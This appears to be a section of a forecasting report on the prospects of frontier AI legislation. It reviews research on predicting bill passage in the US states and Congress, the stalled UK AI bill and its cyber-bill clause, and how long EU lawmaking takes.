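Forecasts improve once a bill starts moving through the legislature. Nay's AUC was 0.85 with the information available at introduction and 0.96 with the latest version of each bill, and the Brier score fell to 0.021. At introduction, context such as the sponsor's party predicted passage better on its own (AUC 0.83) than the bill's text did (0.76). Eidelman and colleagues reached 94% accuracy by adding amendments, votes, committee decisions and readings.

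Much of this gain is close to circular. A bill normally has to leave committee before it reaches the floor, so including the committee's decision in a model already gives it most of the answer. Later versions of the text also give away much of the outcome, because a bill mostly gets a new version when somebody is moving it forward. Nay's newest texts therefore reflect a bill's progress as well as its policy.

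The late signals are still the strongest available, and they are easy to look up. Yano and colleagues report that nearly 90% of House bills approved by committee go on to pass a floor vote. That vote is in only one chamber, which is why fewer than half of the Senate bills that clear committee become law.

Hearings are harder to interpret. Eidelman and colleagues did not include them among the events they used, and a chair can hold a hearing on a bill without planning to advance it. An amendment is more informative when it removes something that opponents or the governor had objected to. A forecaster who waited for SB 53's July amendments would have made a better forecast, but only shortly before the outcome.

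### Language models as forecasters

Large language models might predict passage better than models that count words, because they can read a whole bill. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 99 AI bills whose fate was already settled, 38 of them adopted. The models estimated each bill's chance of passage from a summary and a list of provisions.

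The language model's forecasts had a balanced accuracy of 0.80, while a rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal one scored 0.86. The rule did well because federal bills so rarely pass. Le and colleagues found that only 14 of 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015 had become law. The language model did worse than the rule even though it had been given that rate.

Adding a dated list of the events that preceded each bill raised the score to 0.89. The gain came entirely from the 36% of bills with recorded events. Some of the lists drew on analyses that experts published after the bill, and an analyst who already knows the outcome may pick out the events that seem to explain it.

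The highest score was 0.96, from eight simulated participants who discussed each bill over three rounds. But the models had finished training after 64% of the bills, so they may have remembered some outcomes instead of predicting them. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the passage scores are not a fully controlled test of forecasting. For now, it makes sense to estimate the legislature's base rate before asking a language model about a bill's text.

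Evidence from outside the United States is limited but consistent with the US evidence. Babafemi and Akinfaderin (2020), in *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya*, found a bill's text less useful for predicting passage than its category and the year and month it was introduced. Yun and Lee (2025), in *LegiGPT*, used a language model only to identify transport bills in South Korea's National Assembly, then found that the balance of conservative and progressive sponsors helped explain the bills' outcomes.

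### Lobbying and public opinion

Bill-prediction models mostly leave out a bill's opponents. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and four colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues in Washington, then followed the issues across two Congresses. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of them. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot, as punctuated equilibrium would predict.

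Baumgartner and his colleagues found that defending the existing policy predicted winning better than having more staff, donations and members did. Resources were a poor predictor partly because existing policy already reflects earlier fights, which well-resourced groups had often won. The researchers chose issues that lobbyists were working on, so their results don't cover bills that nobody lobbied on.

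Simply comparing the passage rates of lobbied and unlobbied bills would not measure the effect of lobbying either. In *Which bills are lobbied?*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) predicted from the text alone which US bills had attracted lobbyists, with an AUC above 0.85. Lobbyists focus on recognisable kinds of bill, and those kinds may pass at different rates regardless of lobbying.

The status quo favors opponents of a new law until it passes, and its supporters afterward. Anyone who now wants Congress to override the California, New York and Illinois laws has to overcome the same inertia that protected developers before 2025. For a frontier AI bill, a forecaster should therefore ask who would lose from it and whether they can simply wait, and give less weight to who is spending more.

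Polls often show majorities for regulating AI, but they may be a poor forecast of whether a law will pass. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, health care and education, and compared it with state law. Policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

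States with more public support for a policy were clearly more likely to have it, even after Lax and Phillips controlled for other influences. Policy matched opinion more closely on salient issues and in states with more professional legislatures. Polls are therefore better for ranking states by how likely they are to adopt a policy than for predicting whether a particular state will. A 70% majority on a subject that few voters think about is weak evidence that a bill will pass.

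### The first wave of state AI laws

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful political study of early AI legislation. It covers 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27, and separately analyzes which states adopted AI laws and which legislators voted for them.

The main model of adoption estimates each state's chance of passing its first AI law in a given year and how that chance varies with the year's conditions. States were less likely to adopt when unemployment or inflation was higher. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators avoid AI when the economy is bad because voters see it as a threat to jobs. States with larger economies and states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were more likely to adopt, but these results fell short of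 the usual 5% significance threshold. The governor's party alone, the legislature's average ideology and adoption by neighbouring states made no clear difference.

The economic results are weaker evidence than their statistical significance suggests. The study uses national inflation, so all fifty states share the same value in any year, and there are effectively only about half a dozen inflation readings. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut short many legislative sessions, so states would have passed fewer AI laws that year regardless of concerns about AI and jobs.

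The study's vote analysis covered 32 roll calls and more than 1,700 individual votes. Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for bills that protected consumers, and conservatives were less likely than liberals to do so. Votes on other AI bills, mostly about economic development, showed no clear divide. AI votes became more partisan over the period, and by the last year they were more partisan than the average vote.

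Despite the 16-point gap, these bills would nearly always pass once they reached a final vote, because the model estimated an 84% chance that a Republican would vote yes and a 99.8% chance that a Democrat would. Party probably matters more earlier, when leaders decide which bills get a vote.

In some of the roll-call models, legislators were more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were high, even though states adopted fewer laws at those times. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators support the bills but delay adopting them. It's also possible that leaders let only the least controversial bills reach the floor in a downturn, which would make yes votes more likely and reduce the number of laws.

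### Whether those bills resemble frontier AI bills

The data end in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and mostly cover other kinds of AI bills, such as a Colorado bill on how state agencies use facial recognition and a Utah law that set up a partnership between universities and companies. A bill that makes OpenAI or Google publish a safety plan differs in at least two ways that should affect its chances. Its duties fall on a handful of very large companies that can afford to fight it, and the harm it aims to prevent is mostly in the future, so there are few existing victims to testify for it.

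The study's results for consumer protection bills, the more partisan half of its data, probably carry over to frontier AI bills. Its coders put a bill in that category if it safeguarded the public from misuse of AI, and most frontier AI bills would meet that test. As the adoption results would suggest, California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they enacted their laws. Massachusetts did too, but it had not passed its frontier AI bill by October 2026, so Democratic control isn't enough to ensure passage.

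A newer study, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, includes bills from after ChatGPT's release. It analysed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026, modelling first whether a bill got a floor vote and then whether it was enacted. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement between the parties was the deciding factor in enactment. This is hard to square with Eidelman and colleagues' finding that bipartisan sponsorship was important in 11 legislatures, because their models follow bills only as far as the floor, and at that stage Khan and colleagues found that committee referral mattered more.

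In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues sorted 386 bills from 2025 by subject. By October, states had passed 39% of the bills on responsible governance and 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. The researchers suspect governance bills pass more often because they are standard institution-building that few people oppose. But 80% of the transparency bills were still active, so the final gap may be smaller.

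They also found that one pattern among states that fail to pass AI bills was high income combined with a Democratic-leaning electorate. They speculate that powerful technology companies slow the bills down in such states. But California and New York also fit that pattern, and both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025. Differences between states are evidently of limited use for forecasting a single bill.

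### The signals in order

Some of these features cause passage, while others are only correlated with it. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites a finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have helped, but states that set them up probably already wanted to legislate. A forecaster can still use a feature like this, as long as nobody is manipulating it. If campaigners recruit thirty more cosponsors for a bill because they know forecasters count them, the number rises but the committee chair's intentions don't change.

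The distinction also helps when a signal from one country is applied in another. Majority-party sponsorship helps in Congress largely because the majority controls the timetable. In the UK, ministers control it, so the equivalent signal is whether the bill is a government bill. Bipartisan cosponsorship has no obvious UK counterpart.

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each signal should move a forecast for a frontier AI bill, given the size of its effect and the quality of the evidence.

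| Rank | Signal | When visible | Strength of evidence | Cause or marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval by a committee or the first chamber | After introduction | Strong, in Congress and the states | Both: a required step, but chairs also advance bills they expect to pass |
| 2 | Sponsor belongs to the party that controls the timetable | At introduction | Strong in Congress, uneven in the states | Mostly a cause |
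| 3 | Committee chair's support, or a sponsor on the committee | At introduction | Strong in Congress, fairly strong in the states | Both |
| 4 | Narrow scope and few costly duties | At introduction, and after amendments | Fairly strong but indirect | Probably a cause |
| 5 | Support from both parties | At introduction | Mixed; strongest for state AI bills at enactment | Mostly a marker |
| 6 | No organised group defending the status quo | Often before introduction | Moderate, from 98 federal issues | Probably a cause |
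| 7 | Democrats control the governorship and both chambers | Before introduction | Weak, and tested mainly on older AI bills | Probably a cause |
| 8 | Majority support in polls | Before introduction | Good for ranking states, weak for a yes-or-no forecast | A weak cause |
| 9 | Companion bill in the other chamber | At or soon after introduction | Little separate evidence | Probably a marker |
| 10 | Low unemployment and inflation | Before introduction | Weak, from a few unusual years | Unclear |

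## Read the timetable in the United Kingdom

Most of the signals ranked above can be used only once there is a bill, and the British pledge doesn't have one. Until it does, the best evidence comes from how ministers choose which bills to introduce. That process often starts a year or more before a bill reaches Parliament. Most of it is private, but nearly every stage leaves some public evidence, so a forecaster can check how far a promise has got.

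### How a government bill gets a slot

Before each session, departments bid for places in the legislative programme, following a procedure described in the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation*. A department explains what its bill would do, how long and how controversial it would be, and how close the policy is to being settled. It must also explain why it needs a statute, which is harder when companies already cooperate voluntarily. The Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, a cabinet committee, uses the bids to recommend a programme to the Cabinet. Departments routinely propose more bills than Parliament has time to pass.

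Nobody publishes the bids, but ministers' wording can suggest whether a bill has a slot. A minister who has one usually names the bill and the session, while a minister without one tends to promise legislation "when parliamentary time allows", a stock phrase that doesn't commit the government to anything specific.

The department also needs policy clearance, which means the agreement of other ministers. It usually writes to them all, and any of them can object. The Treasury may object to the cost, or the Foreign Office may worry about the effect on an ally. A department needs the same agreement before it publishes a consultation or a white paper. A published consultation therefore shows that the rest of the government has at least agreed to the questions being asked, and a published policy statement usually shows that it has agreed to most of the policy.

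Next, the department's lawyers write drafting instructions, and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a team of specialist government lawyers, turns them into a bill. The cabinet committee reviews the finished bill again before letting it go to Parliament. Unless ministers publish a draft for comment, the public sees no sign of this stage until the bill is introduced.

The King's Speech then makes the programme public. The government's accompanying notes matter more than the speech because they list the bills. Before a bill is introduced, a place on that list is the best single sign that it will pass, since 30 of the 36 full bills listed in 2024 became law within the session.

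Each House of Parliament debates the bill in principle (the second reading), examines it in committee, can amend it again at report stage and holds a final third reading. The Houses then send amendments back and forth until they agree on one text. A bill falls if it is unfinished when the session ends, unless the House votes to carry it over into the next session. Carry-over is normally open only to bills that have not yet left the House where they started, and no bill can be carried over past a general election.

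### A bill from the same department

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a good comparison for the AI pledge because both were in the same King's Speech and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for both.

| Stage | Public sign | Cyber security bill | Frontier AI pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot in the programme | A named bill in the King's Speech notes | July 2024 | Not listed in 2024 or 2026 |
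| Policy clearance | A consultation or policy statement | April 2025 | Consultation postponed |
| Drafting | A draft bill, if ministers publish one | None published | None published |
| Introduction | First reading | November 2025 | None |
| Debate in principle | Second reading | January 2026 | None |
| End of session | A carry-over motion | Carried over in 2026 | None |
| Agreement between the Houses | Votes on each other's amendments | Began in November 2026 | None |

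DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) appeared about seven months before the bill. Even with a named slot and little organised opposition, the bill took 16 months to go from the King's Speech to introduction. A promise without a slot could easily take longer, so the first year or so of silence on AI was weak evidence of anything.

Supporters of the cyber bill could also point to a disaster. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister Ian Murray opened the second reading debate on 6 January 2026 by recalling the ransomware attack of 3 June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack forced the hospitals to cancel operations. When Labour promised an AI law in its manifesto ten days after the attack, it had no comparable British incident involving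 AI to cite.

The government arranged to carry the bill over, so it did not lapse when the session ended. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed the carry-over, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

### How the AI pledge slipped

The loose wording of the 2024 King's Speech left ministers free to decide whether the pledge needed a bill, and at first they acted as though it did. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at DSIT, told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within a year. He wanted to turn AI companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the government's AI Safety Institute more independent of ministers. The government planned to consult on its proposals first, then postponed the consultation. As far as outsiders could tell, the pledge had not passed policy clearance.

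In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that a short bill once due before Christmas was now unlikely before the summer. The bill would have required companies to hand over large models for the institute to test. The sources said that ministers were reconsidering after Donald Trump's election victory and did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. One source said that a version of the bill had existed for months, while another said there were still no firm proposals.

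In June 2025 the Guardian reported that there would be no bill for at least another year, because ministers wanted a more comprehensive one in the next session that would cover copyright as well as safety. The wider scope made the bill harder to pass. Peers had repeatedly defeated the government over AI and copyright that spring, on a separate data bill, and a comprehensive AI bill would have invited the same dispute. Forecasters also now had to assess a long bill with several sets of opponents instead of a short bill with one main duty.

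When the next session opened in May 2026, the government's programme contained 37 bills, but none on AI. This omission was the most informative event in the sequence because ministers had reportedly been aiming for that session, they had nearly two years to prepare, and the cabinet had found room for other bills.

Keir Starmer's government also explored a law on testing models before release, which was closer to the short bill of 2024. This had not led to a bill when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. The government then abolished DSIT, moving science and innovation to the business department and digital policy to the culture department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office and gained a seat in the Cabinet. An AI taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, now reports to the prime minister.

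It's hard to say whether this reorganisation helps the pledge. The subject has moved closer to the prime minister, who can get a bill into the programme if he wants one. But the department that would have bid for the slot no longer exists, and two ministers in different departments now explain the government's position on AI law.

### The October 2026 clause

After public concern about AI rose sharply in September 2026, ministers turned to the cyber bill, then in the House of Lords. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) described peers' call for stronger emergency powers to shut dangerous systems down.

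On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how the bill could deal better with AI-driven cyber attacks and with loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human oversight (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He mentioned near-miss reporting and ways to share lessons from AI incidents. The government tabled its new clause a week later.

Accounts of what the clause does differ a good deal. According to Telecompaper, the government wants the clause to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an Act), after consulting industry.

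Smith (2026) reads the bill much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A foreign developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relies on its model.

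Both accounts can be true if the clause mostly gives ministers powers. Smith describes the most they could do with those powers, and the government describes what it says it wants to do. Smith was writing as a critic, and ministers have an interest in making the clause sound modest. The consultation and the regulations will determine how broadly it applies. Even on the broad reading, a developer's duties would depend on its connection to essential services, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would probably not be covered if no essential service, such as a power company, used it.

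Amendments must be relevant to a bill's subject, so ministers could not use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to enact everything in the 2024 pledge. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, Narayan defended the bill's tight scope, arguing that it should concentrate on services whose failure would threaten lives. Its ordinary duties fall on operators and their suppliers. According to Business Quarter, a regulated company would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.

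The government added the clause at report stage in the Lords, normally the last stage at which peers can make substantial changes. Smith expected it to get a single day of real scrutiny, on 26 October. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill months earlier, so they could consider the clause only as part of a batch of Lords amendments, which they took on 24 November. The Lords were due to look at the bill again on 7 December. By this point the Houses were arguing only about particular amendments, and the bill was close to royal assent.

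Enactment would probably not fulfil the pledge under the forecasting question set earlier, which excludes Acts that only let ministers make rules later. The question also requires royal assent, which secondary legislation does not receive. If ministers used the clause in 2027 to make OpenAI report serious incidents, developers would have a binding duty, but the question could still close as "no". Anyone forecasting the British case should decide now whether to count such regulations, since counting them would raise the probability considerably.

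### The government's case against a bill

Ministers have given two main arguments against a separate AI bill. Narayan made one at Labour's conference in autumn 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

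The legal half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, which a developer can avoid by buying licences. The argument also covers only training in the UK. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in the UK. Most of the models that worry ministers come from the United States and China, and copyright law does not stop British companies from using them.

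Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a better argument on 6 December, starting from the same fact that the leading developers are foreign. He argued that if Parliament imposed duties they disliked, they could keep their best models out of Britain. The country would then lose the economic benefits and defensive uses while the models kept improving elsewhere. He also said that rules with nobody to regulate are as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*), and that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

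Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, which has the AI Act. The gap suggests that regulation as strict as the EU's would affect about one more release in 25, a real loss but far from being cut off from new models. Frontier AI duties may explain little of the gap, because the EU's privacy and competition rules also differ from Britain's, and the UK's 7% arose without any frontier AI law.

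Reynolds could fairly reply that the EU is a much larger market. A company might accept a costly rule to keep 450 million potential customers but not to keep 70 million. The figures also combine delays with refusals, so we can learn little from them about how long British users waited.

His objection is stronger against some bills than others. He was speaking about a law requiring independent testing before release, which no US state yet has. California, New York and Illinois have transparency and incident-reporting laws that cover the same companies. A British Act that copied those laws would require developers to send similar documents to one more government, which seems unlikely to make a company leave.

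### Voluntary testing

A separate worry behind the argument about access concerns the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The government founded it in 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. It now has more than 100 technical specialists, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. Each company therefore decides what to share, how early, and with which safeguards switched on.

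The arrangement has produced results that outside researchers could not easily have obtained. Narayan told MPs that in October 2026 the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Constantin reports that the institute found two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. Companies also benefit because the institute's staff can look for dangers that the developers lack the expertise or security clearances to study.

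Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. A company that expects test results to lead to fines has an incentive to share less, and a British court order would be of little use if the model, the staff and the computers were all in California.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Its November 2026 report points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Narayan's statement gives the committee some support. He described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain" access, including a gathering of developers hosted by the King in Scotland. If ministers had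 to work that hard to keep access, it was less secure than they had previously suggested.

A statute would matter most if a company refused to cooperate. The government could already complain or ask Washington for help, but a statute would also let it threaten to restrict sales in Britain. The strength of that threat would depend on how much the company values the British market. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, relies on that market power when he argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

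### The case for a bill

Byrne's committee is the most useful guide to what a British bill might contain. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to halt deployment. Others concern liability, whistleblowers, and openly downloadable models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The October clause might partly fill the gap on incident reporting. On Smith's reading, it would also give ministers some access to models, but it would leave most of the list untouched.

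Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so the demand for legislation isn't confined to the opposition. This matters less than it would in Washington, because a Commons select committee doesn't control the timetable and can't bring a bill to a vote, whereas the chair of a congressional committee often can. The select committee's main leverage is the convention that the government replies to its reports within two months.

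The recommendations may be harder to enact because they are so broad. The committee wants targeted regulation, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also asks ministers for a strategy showing how all of these fit together. The government could pass a short bill covering two or three of the ten gaps, but if it wanted to wait, it could spend a year writing the strategy.

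The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, has also argued for legislation. It is concerned with rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, so the law it wants would probably apply well beyond a few frontier developers. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports the judgement that no country's present approach to AI is fit for purpose.

OpenAI's support for a bill is more relevant to Reynolds's argument. A company that asks for a law is unlikely to leave because it gets one, although it may want a lighter law than the committee does. OpenAI's support is also weak evidence of what other developers would do, and Reynolds's fear would be justified if even one leading company withdrew.

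### Why no bill has appeared

Lack of time doesn't fit the record well, though it is the explanation that would embarrass ministers least. The 2024–26 session lasted 21 months, long enough for Parliament to pass dozens of Acts, and the original AI bill was meant to be short. In autumn 2026, ministers went from exploring options for an AI clause to tabling its text in about six weeks. Time does help explain why they put it in the cyber bill, which was already near the end of its passage. DSIT was also handling other bills in 2024 and 2025, so its staff may have been a tighter constraint than the parliamentary calendar.

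The lack of an agreed proposal explains more of the delay, which fits Kingdon's account. The government first planned a short bill on testing, then a comprehensive one that included copyright, then went back to pre-release testing, before ministers settled for a clause about cyber incidents. Breese describes a government still unable to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

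Ministers could have borrowed from California's law, enacted by the end of September 2025, or from an earlier British version that the Guardian's sources had mentioned. They could have settled on a proposal if they had wanted to, so the drift in the plan looks partly like a result of their doubts.

Ministerial turnover may have delayed the bill by some months in 2026, when DSIT disappeared, but the pledge was already in trouble by then. Kyle ran DSIT for 14 months after the election, and the bill slipped twice during that time. Narayan has been AI minister since September 2025, under two prime ministers. Reynolds was business secretary in 2024 and 2025 too, before serving as chief whip.

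Pressure from the United States best fits the timing of the delay. The bill was on course until Trump won the election in November 2024, and slipped soon afterwards. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, though the government said it objected to the text and was not doing Washington a favour. In September 2025 the two countries signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power that included cooperation between the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. The deal did not forbid an AI law, but it gave ministers something to lose if they annoyed the United States.

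That explanation has problems as well. The evidence for it in 2025 comes largely from anonymous sources, and nobody has published an American demand that Britain drop the bill. Washington paused the technology deal in December 2025 over wider trade disagreements, and no AI bill followed. Britain also kept its digital services tax and went on enforcing the Online Safety Act despite American objections to both, so ministers evidently can regulate American technology companies when they care enough. They more likely feared trouble than obeyed an instruction, and that fear can outlast any particular administration.

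In 2024 ministers wanted to write voluntary testing into law, but by 2026 they thought a law might destroy it, because they had changed their view of how American companies and the American government would react to one. The success of the testing cannot explain the change by itself, since the testing was already under way when Labour made its promise.

Access to American models therefore looks like the main reason for the delay since early 2025, with an unsettled proposal making it worse. If so, a gap in the legislative programme makes little difference to the pledge's chances, though it would raise them if lack of time were the problem. The events to watch for are those that change the risk of legislating. One is a developer refusing to let the institute test a major model, because ministers would no longer have the cooperation they are trying to protect. Another is a federal testing law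 in the United States, because companies would then gain little by avoiding Britain.

### The dates that remain

The question used here closes on 31 December 2028. Bills announced in 2024 took a median of about nine months from introduction to royal assent, so a typical bill would need to be introduced by the end of March 2028. The most important date is therefore the next King's Speech, and nobody outside the government knows when it will be. If the present session lasts a year, the speech will come around May 2027, leaving ten months to introduce a bill. If the session is as long as the previous one, the speech will come in February 2028, leaving only a few weeks.

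Ministers may also prefer to wait for other countries. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham has promised to use it to work towards a global code on AI. The Commons committee wants Britain to use the presidency to secure a convention on AI safety. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so if the government put an international agreement first, it would be unlikely to introduce a domestic bill before 2028.

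Some evidence will arrive sooner. The government's reply to the committee is due around 18 January 2027, and its position on statutory access to models will be better evidence than another general promise to legislate where necessary. After the cyber bill receives royal assent, the consultation on the AI clause should show whether ministers intend to put duties on developers or only on the organisations that use their models. A consultation on a separate frontier AI bill would be a much stronger sign than either, because it would mean the rest of the Cabinet had agreed to let the proposal go ahead.

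## Read the timetable in the European Union

British ministers can promise a law, introduce it and use their majority to pass it. In the EU, the European Commission promises and proposes a law, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament, which voters elect every five years, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments meet. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both whether the Commission will propose the law and whether Parliament and the Council will then agree on a text.

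Once there is a proposal, it is likely to become law. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) counts proposals between July 1999 and August 2024 under the ordinary procedure, which gives Parliament and the Council equal power. The two institutions adopted 2,201 proposals, and 121 were still pending. Another 260 were withdrawn or rejected, so about 89% of the settled proposals became law. That is slightly higher than the 83% for full bills in Britain's 2024 King's Speech, but the EU figure has no time limit, so a proposal that took six years counts as a success.

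### From the pledge to the proposal

The Commission does much of its preparation in public. For a major law, it normally publishes an outline of the options, consults for about 12 weeks and writes an impact assessment, which its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of artificial intelligence liability directive* dates these steps for a proposal to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. The Commission published the outline in June 2021, consulted from October to January and issued the proposal in September 2022, 15 months after the outline.

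The Commission also publishes a work programme every year, usually in the autumn. It lists the proposals it plans to make and, in an annex, the pending ones it intends to withdraw.

The AI Act went through the same preparation, which made its original deadline unrealistic. Ursula von der Leyen made her pledge in July 2019 and took office that December, so her 100 days ran out in early March 2020. A 12-week consultation alone would have taken 84 of those days. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a white paper setting out options for regulation, and took comments until June. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first impact assessment in December 2020, and the Commission had to rewrite it before proposing the law in April 2021, 13 months late. Forecasters should discount any Commission promise of a major new law within a few months.

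### Two positions and a closed negotiation

In the Council, national officials negotiate the text line by line in a working party. One country holds the Council's presidency for six months, runs the meetings and drafts compromise texts. Its ministers want results before their turn ends. Kirpsza (2022), in *Time is of the essence*, cites earlier research which found that decisions come faster towards the end of a presidency. The AI Act fits that pattern. The Council settled its position in December 2022, near the end of the Czech presidency, and negotiators reached the final deal in December 2023, near the end of the Spanish one.

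Many of the drafts appear in the Council's public register. One document from the Council of the EU (2026) collects comments from 21 governments on the presidency's second compromise text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package that postponed parts of the AI Act. Comments were due on 26 February 2026, and the Council adopted its position on 13 March. A second or third compromise text is probably a better sign that a law is advancing than ministers' statements about it.

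Most laws need a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. One government cannot block an AI law, but four can if together they represent more than 35% of the population.

One or more parliamentary committees amend the proposal, and the full Parliament then confirms the result as its negotiating position. The vote counts are public. Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation on the final text. Nobody publishes minutes, but a forecaster can compare Parliament's position with the Council's beforehand and see what the negotiators still have to settle.

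After negotiators reach a deal, national ambassadors approve it, Parliament and the Council vote, and lawyers and translators finish the text. These steps are usually formalities. The Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026) notes that Parliament's vote on the omnibus reflected the agreed compromise and "should, therefore, be acceptable to the Council". The Council approved the omnibus a week later. But deals sometimes fail at this stage. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a directive on companies' responsibility for their supply chains. Governments refused to endorse it in early 2024 and accepted it only after narrowing it.

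An election is a softer deadline in the EU than in Britain or the United States, because a Commission proposal does not lapse when Parliament's term ends. Negotiators still hurry, because the new Parliament has to form committees before it can take up a proposal and may have different priorities. According to Table.Media's *102 open legislative proposals* (2024), 102 files were still open in mid-January 2024, and trilogues had to finish by 9 February to allow a final vote before that June's election. Brussels Signal (2023) had reported on a leaked document that gave a later cut-off of mid-March for laws to be published in the autumn.

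The rush probably affects the published averages too. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024) reports that first-reading agreements took an average of 15 months in the first four and a half years of the 2019–24 term, against 18 in the previous term. Some of that apparent speed-up was presumably temporary, because the average did not yet include the slow files that finished in the final rush.

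### What makes a proposal slow

The proposals that Bressanelli and colleagues studied took an average of 639 days, or 21 months, to pass. The 2,139 proposals in their main dataset spent a total of 46,113 months under negotiation, and about 2,020 became law, so a proposal's chance of passing was roughly 4.4% a month. If that chance were constant, 26% of proposals would still be unadopted after 30 months. The actual share was about 18%, so the chance must be lower at first and higher later. The AI Act was among the one in ten adopted proposals that took more than three years.

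The researchers compare proposals using hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means that a proposal with a given feature is half as likely to be adopted in any month as an otherwise similar proposal without it.

| Feature of the proposal | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Responds directly to a crisis | 1.78 |
| National leaders mentioned it at a summit in the past year | 1.23 |
| Creates a new law instead of amending one | 1.03 (no clear effect) |
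| More newspaper coverage, per unit on a logarithmic scale | 0.90 |
| Expands the EU's powers | 0.85 |
| Is a directive, which each country must write into its own law | 0.78 |
| Appears as a priority in the Commission's work programme | 0.64 |
| Twice as many recitals (the numbered reasons that open an EU law) | about 0.72 |

The ratios multiply. Suppose two proposals are otherwise similar, but the first expands the EU's powers, is on the Commission's priority list and has twice as many recitals. Its monthly chance of adoption is 0.85 × 0.64 × 0.72, or 39%, of the second's. If the second has a 5% chance each month, the first has 2%. The chance of still being pending after two years is then 62% for the first and 29% for the second.

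Some of these ratios are more useful for identifying slow proposals than for explaining the delay. The Commission's priority list probably doesn't slow proposals down. Bressanelli and colleagues suggest that the listed proposals are more controversial and need the push. Their measure of newspaper coverage runs from proposal to adoption, so slow proposals had more time to attract articles, and delay may account for some of the extra coverage.

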